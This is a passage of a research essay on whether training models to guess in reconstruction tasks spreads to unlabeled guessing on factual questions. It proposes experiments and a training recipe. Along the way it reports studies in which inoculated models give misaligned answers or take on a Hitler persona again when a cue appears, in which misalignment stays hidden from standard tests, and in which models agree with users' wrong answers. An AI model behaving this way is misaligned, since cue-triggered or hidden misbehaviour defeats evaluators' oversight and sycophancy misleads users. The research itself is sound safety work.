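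Separating guessing from hedging may be difficult, because an invitation to guess tends to elicit both. Wichers and colleagues ran into this problem with other pairs of traits. They trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief replies, with an instruction to be brief. When later prompted without the instruction, the model kept most of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. But when they trained it on empathetic, playful replies with an instruction to be playful, the model also failed to learn empathy, because playful replies tend to be empathetic.

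Their experiment on agreeing with users shows how much the exact wording of a request can matter. They trained Gemma 2B on math questions in which the user's proposed answer was always right, so the model also learned to agree with wrong answers. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but did little to reduce agreement. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" did reduce agreement, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. A request to "write the paragraph in full" could similarly account for the fluent prose but not for the guesses in it.

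### When the behavior comes back

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that a cue can still trigger a behavior after inoculation. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions answered with details from Hitler's life, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the same unusual format as those questions, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time. They then trained ten other copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten rarely or never gave that name without the instruction, but did so almost every time with it.

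Other instructions also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some copies but raised the rate to 90% in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back at a substantial rate. But when the researchers used a different inoculation prompt, about answering personal questions as a famous person might, only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

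For approximate tasks, guessing is supposed to return when the original request does, since the model should guess when someone asks for a reconstruction. The problem arises if a factual question also makes guessing return.

The other tests mostly measured emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful response makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In one test, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" (*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, 2026). The table compares this test with two experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

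| Training data | Cue added in testing | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Mention of preparing a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat (GPT-4o) | Request to format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Bad advice, with the "evil assistant" instruction (Qwen2.5-7B) | The same instruction | 1.2% | 48.1% |

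The last figure partly reflects obedience, because the cue is an open request for malice. The teaching experiment is closest to a request for a reconstruction. The user's messages gave a legitimate reason for the behavior, in many different wordings, and this largely kept the bad effects out of ordinary conversations. GPT-4o, trained on the same data, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time even with the cue.

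The mixture with ordinary chat had no inoculation prompt, but the ordinary examples were enough to hide the problem in standard tests. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, misalignment without the cue stayed below 0.4%. A topic can also serve as a cue. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip and to none from a user bored on a road trip. If most reconstructions in training came from council notes, extra guessing might appear mainly on questions about councils.

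In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for obviously incorrect answers. They removed any answer with a disclaimer, so the training data resembled unlabeled guessing. But the main results concern misaligned answers to other questions, not whether the models still answered trivia correctly.

That experiment also compared sources of training data. With the original instruction restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses and 21.6% after training on another model's. The version trained on its own responses gave no misaligned answers when instructed to give "obvious" or "right" answers to trivia. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own responses, so these results are mildly encouraging for a developer who rewards labeled reconstructions.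 Including the model's reasoning in the training data also lowered the rate of misaligned answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the original instruction was 3.1% with the reasoning included and 6.3% with it removed.

There is less evidence from reinforcement learning. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's production training. Dubiński and colleagues point out that those tests left out the inoculation prompt, so they don't show how often the behavior would return if a cue were present.

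### Similar wording is an unreliable guide

Kwon and colleagues tested whether only prompts worded like the training requests bring a trained behavior back. They gave inoculated models many different system prompts and measured how often the behavior returned under each one. They also measured each prompt's similarity to the training prompts in two ways. They used a separate language model to compare the wording and meaning of the texts, and they compared the trained model's internal states just before it began to answer.

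| Model and behavior | Correlation with similarity of the text | Correlation with similarity of internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, misalignment | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misalignment | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, capital letters | −0.24 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, capital letters | −0.19 | 0.92 |

The internal comparison was better in every case, and the text comparison was useless for capital letters. This helps explain why an instruction with the opposite meaning can act as a cue, since the model may represent "always" and "never" versions of an instruction similarly. The results are only correlations from two sizes of one model family, so they don't establish that similar internal states cause the behavior to return. Still, a developer would learn more from comparing a model's internal states on birth-year questions and reconstruction requests than from comparing their wording.

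### Mixing in ordinary prompts

When every training example has the same instruction, none shows the model how to behave without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) describes six experiments that removed the instruction from a small part of the data. In each, most training responses combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as writing French in capital letters, and another 5% had only the wanted trait. The researchers kept the inoculation prompt on the mixed examples but gave the clean ones a variety of ordinary prompts, including neutral instructions, unrelated text and instructions that ruled out the unwanted trait. They also repeated the clean examples until they made up 25% of the training.

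In all six experiments, the unwanted trait appeared in responses to ordinary prompts less often than with standard inoculation. The models also kept more of the wanted trait on average, and emergent misalignment fell in the three experiments with harmful advice.

Repeating the clean examples accounted for only part of the improvement, since the models improved less when the researchers repeated them just as often but left the inoculation prompt on everything. Using many different prompts on the clean examples reduced leakage more on average than using a single standard prompt. In the experiment that taught a model to state its confidence without writing poetically, the single prompt caused more leakage than inoculating everything. With repetition, a small set of clean examples kept leakage about as low as when distinct clean examples made up 25% or 50% of the data.

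Leakage rose substantially when sorting mistakes put responses with the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts, but hardly changed when they put clean responses under the inoculation prompt. For approximate tasks, the equivalent of the first mistake would be leaving unlabeled guesses among the answers to plain factual questions, which is easy to do because a lucky guess looks just like a known answer.

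The clean examples also had to show the wanted trait. In the French experiment, clean responses that were neither in French nor in capitals stopped the model from writing in capitals, but it then hardly used French. This suggests that getting labels on factual questions requires training on some labeled answers to plain questions, not only abstentions.

### Factual questions that sound like invitations

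These results suggest less spillover when every reconstruction request in training explicitly calls for an approximation than when the requests read like ordinary questions. A bare instruction to "restore the original text", like the one GPT-4 drafted for its own compressed stories, calls for an exact answer even though the model has to guess. Training on many such requests would not teach the model to guess only when users ask it to.

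After training with open invitations to guess, a model should be fairly unlikely to guess in response to "When was she born?" It is more likely to guess in response to "Roughly when was she born?", because that question asks for an approximation, as the training requests did. Attempting an answer to that question more often isn't necessarily a fault, since the user has accepted an estimate. Only unlabeled guesses would count toward spillover.

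If prohibitions can act as cues for guessing, as they did for the persona, a question such as "What year was she born? Please don't guess." could produce more guesses than the plain question. A birth-year question might also produce more guesses when it follows a reconstruction in the same conversation, because the earlier request is still in the model's context. Nobody seems to have tested either case.

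Guessing also differs from the traits in most of these experiments because many models already guess at facts, whereas models rarely cheat on simple programs or answer English questions in Spanish until trained to. This makes it easy to find an instruction that elicits guessing, which should help inoculation. However, training on reconstructions could also bring guessing back just by making models less likely to abstain.

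Labels are also harder to judge when a question asks for a rough answer. If the model answers "around 1846", the reader can't tell whether it rounded a date it knows or made one up.

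## How to test for spillover and train against it

Nobody appears to have trained a model on labeled approximations and then tested it on closed factual questions. The nearest experiment rewarded creative writing and did not involve labels. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sought to make a model both creative and faithful to its sources, and they trained one version on creativity alone for comparison. For that version, they gave Qwen3-4B 3,000 creative writing requests and rewarded it when a grading model preferred its text to a reference answer. They then tested it on summarizing documents and answering questions from them, two tasks that allow no invention.

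The share of summaries containing unsupported statements rose from 7.3% to 24.3%. The share of unsupported answers fell from 3.3% to 2.7%, a difference of about 16 answers in 2,556, which could easily be chance. The training therefore affected another open-ended writing task but not question answering. The summaries kept getting longer during training, which left more room for errors.

This is mildly reassuring about birth years, but the documents contained the information the model needed, so it had little reason to guess. Each result comes from a single training run. The researchers used their own grading model to detect unsupported statements, and it caught only 61% of the flawed summaries in a set that people had checked.

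Comparing finished models doesn't answer the question either. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) compares imagination and hallucination in 79 models and finds reliable correlations between only some of their subtypes. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show what happens to a model when training rewards it for guessing.

### A proposed experiment

Researchers could take a chat model that often abstains when it doesn't know a fact and train five copies of it, each on a different set of, say, 10,000 examples.

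| Training set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Labeled | Reconstructions that mark their guesses |
| Unlabeled | The same reconstructions without the labels |
| Mixed | Labeled reconstructions, plus factual questions with "I don't know" where the model lacks the answer |
| Refusing | The same reconstruction requests, with refusals |
| Unrelated | Tasks that need no guessing, such as translation |

The starting model should write the reconstructions itself, so that training teaches it as few new facts as possible. The mixed set also needs some factual questions that the model can answer, paired with plain answers. Otherwise "I don't know" would be the right response to every factual question in training, and the model could learn to refuse factual questions in general. Mathematics would be a poor choice for the unrelated set, because Song and colleagues found that rewarding right answers in mathematics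 reduces refusals elsewhere.

This experiment takes less compute with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning. But the worry is about rewards, so researchers should repeat it with reinforcement learning, using the same requests and rewarding the kind of response that each set contains.

Before training, researchers would ask the starting model each test question about 20 times in several wordings, telling it to give its best guess because it might otherwise abstain on questions it can answer. A question counts as known if nearly every answer is right and unknown if none is. The rest belong in a separate group. Some questions will land in the wrong group by chance, so accuracy on "known" questions may drop slightly even if training has no effect. The copy trained on unrelated tasks shows how much change to expect from chance and from fine-tuning in general.

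The main measurements are the attempt rate, the label rate, accuracy on known questions, and the share of unknown questions that get an unlabeled false answer. That share equals the earlier formula for unlabeled falsehoods, divided by $N$.

Some test questions should be about invented people. An invented botanist has no correct birth year, so a model can't get the answer right by luck. But a model may decline these questions because it doesn't recognize the name, while it would still guess at an obscure fact about a famous person. Results for invented people should therefore be kept separate from results for real people.

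Other questions should resemble the training tasks, such as "Restore the missing year: the schoolteacher was born in ____." Researchers could also try "Roughly when was she born?" and "Please don't guess." They could also ask the plain question after a reconstruction in the same conversation.

They should also check whether the model recalls details it invented in training, such as the £2.4 million cost of the bridge repair. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models generally still recalled reinforced falsehoods after a second pass through the training data. Lightly penalizing drift from the starting model reduced the average rise in recall only from 5.7 to 5.1 percentage points.

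### What each result would mean

The table compares each result with the copy trained on unrelated tasks, except in the last row.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A general habit of guessing without labels | The labeled and unlabeled sets both increase unlabeled falsehoods on plain questions |
| Guessing and labeling carry over together | The labeled set increases attempts and labels, with little change in unlabeled falsehoods |
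| Guessing depends on the wording | Guessing increases only on questions that resemble the training tasks |
| One threshold for all requests | The labeled and unlabeled sets increase attempts on factual questions, and the refusing set reduces them |
| Forgetting | Accuracy on known questions falls, but attempts on unknown ones don't change |
| A side effect of any fine-tuning | All five copies abstain less than the starting model, by similar amounts |

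Several of these explanations could be true together. If the labeled set causes fewer unlabeled falsehoods than the unlabeled set, the labels partly prevent spillover. If the mixed set causes even fewer, adding factual questions helps too, unless the model has also started refusing questions it can answer.

Researchers should also repeat Kumaran and colleagues' confidence test before and after training, because a model can guess more without becoming more confident. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain.

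### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the copy trained on unrelated tasks gives unlabeled false answers to 10% of unknown questions, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 13% in another copy. If the two copies answer separate sets of questions, each needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.13 \times 0.87\,]}{(0.13-0.10)^2} \approx 1{,}770 .$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. At the assumed rates of unlabeled false answers, the copies would give about 177 and 230 of them. A 90% chance of detection would take about 2,370 questions.

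These figures are for a single comparison. Comparing four copies with the unrelated one, using a stricter threshold to allow for the extra comparisons, takes about 2,500 questions at the original 80%. All of them must be unknown to the model. If 36% of the collected questions are unknown, as in Gekhman and colleagues' data, researchers would have to collect about 7,000.

Giving every copy the same questions usually reduces the number of questions needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Wrong with Confidence* to study missing information. They asked five open models 142 factual questions, both in full and without a key detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" with Geronimo's name left out. In 469 cases, a model answered both versions. It was right only on the full version in 97 of these cases and only on the incomplete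 version in 20. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only cases like these 117, where one answer was right and the other wrong.

For a rise from 10% to 13%, the number of questions depends on how many responses change in each direction.

| Become unlabeled falsehoods | Stop being unlabeled falsehoods | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | About 610 |
| 9% | 6% | About 1,310 |

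A model that already guesses often is also a poor choice for the test, because a small rise from a high starting rate is hard to detect. If the copies answer separate questions, detecting a rise from 60% to 63% takes about 4,100 questions per copy.

Grading errors further increase the number of questions needed. If a grader correctly identifies 88% of unlabeled falsehoods and 88% of other responses, a real rise from 10% to 13% appears as a rise from 19.6% to 21.9%. Detecting it takes about 5,000 separate questions per copy. More questions won't help if training changes the wording of labels and the grader misreads the new wording.

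They also won't remove variation between training runs, which made some of Terven and colleagues' comparisons change direction. If the rate of unlabeled falsehoods has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between otherwise identical runs, researchers need about seven runs on each training set, even if they measure the rate perfectly. With a standard deviation of 1 point, two runs are enough.

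### Deciding what counts as a label

Careful human graders can still apply the wrong rule. Two members of Sadi and colleagues' team scored the responses and agreed on correctness 92.5% of the time in a shared sample, but both had counted many requests for clarification as wrong answers. A later check changed 247 of the 1,420 factual grades to abstentions. The graders also often disagreed about which answers were hedged, until they reread the definitions and rescored the shared sample.

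To avoid this confusion, graders can record separately whether a response gives an answer and whether it expresses doubt about that answer.

| Response to the birth-year question | Gives an answer | Has a label |
|---|---|---|
| "1846." | Yes | No |
| "Around 1846." | Yes | No |
| "Probably 1846, but I'm guessing." | Yes | Yes |
| "I don't know. It may have been 1846." | Yes | Yes |
| "I can make mistakes. She was born in 1846." | Yes | No |
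| "Which schoolteacher do you mean?" | No | Not applicable |

The second row is debatable, so researchers could report such answers separately.

Whoever grades the label shouldn't see the correct answer, because knowing that 1846 is wrong could affect how they read the wording. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a suitable method, in which several language models rate from 0 to 100 how confident a sentence sounds, using only its wording and a list of phrases that people have rated. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-5's ratings of this kind with their own on 100 answers and found a rank correlation of 0.92, so a strong model can probably do most of the grading.

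To detect blanket disclaimers, researchers should report label rates separately for known and unknown questions. The hedges in Sadi and colleagues' study carried a little information, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%.

A label can also be too far from the claim. A reconstruction might begin with "some details are approximate" and give a birth year three paragraphs later, so a reader who copies only the sentence with the birth year loses the warning. One strict rule is to show the grader only the sentence with the answer and the sentences next to it, and count a label only if it clearly applies to that answer. For comparison, a looser rule counts labels anywhere in the visible response. Neither rule should count doubts in hidden reasoning.

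Counting only false answers also misses lucky guesses, so researchers should count every unlabeled answer to a question the model doesn't know the answer to. Some of the right answers may come from knowledge that was missed when the questions were first sorted into known and unknown.

### What existing tests can show

*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, describes measures that sort responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. These measures have no category for labeled guesses, so anyone who uses them has to count each labeled guess as one of the three.

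AbstentionBench generally counts a labeled guess as an abstention, so a falling score suggests that a model is giving more answers without a clear warning. This makes the test useful for detecting spillover, but the score can't show whether the model is attempting more questions or labeling fewer of its guesses. Most of the test's questions that call for abstention also aren't closed factual questions. Kirichenko and colleagues measured 88% accuracy for the language model that grades responses, which sees reference answers and whether the tested model was supposed to abstain. Their results cover older models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

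A closer match is AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its main score as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. They also report a hallucination rate,

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{abstained}} .$$

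This is close to the attempt rate on unknown questions but leaves out lucky guesses. The table gives results from the November 2025 launch, so it is not a current ranking. The last column and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% |
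| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

Haiku got less than half as many right as GPT-5, but also less than half as many wrong.

AA-Omniscience can't measure labels properly, because its prompt asks for "JUST the answer" or an admission of ignorance. Its grading instructions treat "I am not aware" followed by two possible names as no attempt. "Probably" followed by a wrong name would presumably count as an error, although both responses are labeled guesses. A change in wording alone could change a model's score. The prompt also tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so the test doesn't show what a model does without that advice.

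Sadi and colleagues told the models only to answer accurately and concisely, so their results from May 2026 are more informative about labels that nobody asked for.

| Model | Wrong answers without a hedge |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 71.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 82.5% |

About a tenth of the questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models couldn't see. On the complete questions, about 30% of all responses were wrong and unhedged. The graders didn't count "likely" as a hedge, so the grading somewhat understates how often the models labeled their guesses.

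*KGHaluBench* (2026), another factual test, can help researchers choose a starting model. GPT-oss-20B abstained on 55.9% of its questions, GPT-5-mini on 49.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 49.4%. Two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions, but Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on less than 3%. Llama would therefore be much better for studying the loss of abstention.

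System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes include factual tests. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite, gives a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A model with 50% right and 30% wrong gets the same net score as one with 30% right and 10% wrong, although it makes three times as many errors. Even separate figures for right and wrong answers can't isolate the effect of approximate tasks, because successive models differ in many parts of their training.

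### A training recipe

The following recipe combines results from separate experiments, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

| Step | What experiments support | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ask openly for an approximation, in varied wording | Suitable instructions can limit other trained behaviors | They limit guessing too |
| Use the model's own reconstructions and keep invented details vague | Learning unfamiliar facts can damage old ones, and self-distillation reduces the damage | Vague reconstructions cause little forgetting |
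| Put a label beside each guess, with wording that matches the model's confidence | This works after training on factual questions | Labels learned on reconstructions appear on factual answers |
| Add factual questions under varied ordinary prompts, with plain answers, labeled guesses and abstentions | Unanswerable problems in the training mix can restore refusals | The combination prevents spillover |
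| Penalize wrong factual answers, with a smaller penalty if they have a label | Penalties for errors increase abstention | The smaller penalty encourages useful labels |
| Reward writing quality only when every guess has a label | A similar rule for unsupported statements gave good results | It works for labels |
| Finish with mostly factual training | This order reduced unsupported statements in summaries | It protects answers from memory |

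The evidence for the third step comes from Eikema and colleagues, who trained three open models to hedge their own answers. For each question, they sampled ten answers, measured how much the others agreed with each one, and added matching hedges, such as "possible" for about 50% agreement and "very likely" for 80–90%.

Unlike the experiments on trained percentages, this one used prompts that didn't ask for uncertainty. The researchers scored each answer by how closely its wording matched how often the model agreed with itself. A score of 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to confidence, and 1 is a perfect match. For OLMo 2 13B, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on questions from the collection used in training. It reached 0.76 and 0.77 on two other collections, while accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Hedges within the sentence worked better than hedges after it.

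This is good evidence that trained labels can appear unprompted on new factual questions, but not that labels trained on reconstructions would carry over to such questions. The method also has a weakness, since answers can agree and still be wrong. A model that wrongly says "1846" every time would learn to call that answer certain. When its certainty was low, one trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that a particular person had directed a film, where "I don't know" would be more useful. A developer could replace the least certain answers with abstentions.

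The sixth step adapts a rule from Yu and colleagues' full method. They give a text 1 point for faithfulness if it has no unsupported statements, and otherwise a negative score equal to its unsupported share. Suppose a dull but faithful text earns 0 for writing, while a vivid one earns 1 but is 5% unsupported. Averaging the two rewards barely separates the texts, giving the dull one 0.50 and the vivid one 0.475. If the writing reward applies only to faithful texts, the dull one scores 1 and the vivid one −0.05.

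With the averaged reward, 3.7% of Qwen3-4B's summaries contained unsupported statements, compared with 1.1% with the full method. The full method also changed the order of the training data, so the reward rule may not account for the whole difference. For reconstructions, the grader would look for unlabeled invented details, and any it missed could still earn the writing reward.

Yu and colleagues also tested the order of training. When they began mostly with creative writing and moved gradually to tasks that require faithfulness, 1.1% of summaries had unsupported statements. A constant mixture gave 4.1%. The reverse order gave 9.6%, which is worse than before training, although it produced the best creative writing. These are single runs, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't leave the approximate tasks until last. Some of these tasks should remain in the final stage so that the model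 doesn't start refusing them again; Yu and colleagues kept 5% creative writing at the end.

When developers choose which trained version to release, they also need to use tests that reward appropriate expressions of uncertainty, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Otherwise they could follow every training step and still release the version that guesses most.

If the finished model still gives more unlabeled false answers, the developer can use the measurements from the proposed experiment to decide what to adjust. If the model attempts more questions, the developer should add abstentions to the factual examples or increase the penalty for errors. If the attempt rate hasn't risen but the model labels fewer of its guesses, the training should include more labeled answers to plain questions. If the problem appears only when a question resembles a reconstruction request, the training should include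 factual questions with that wording, paired with the responses the developer wants.
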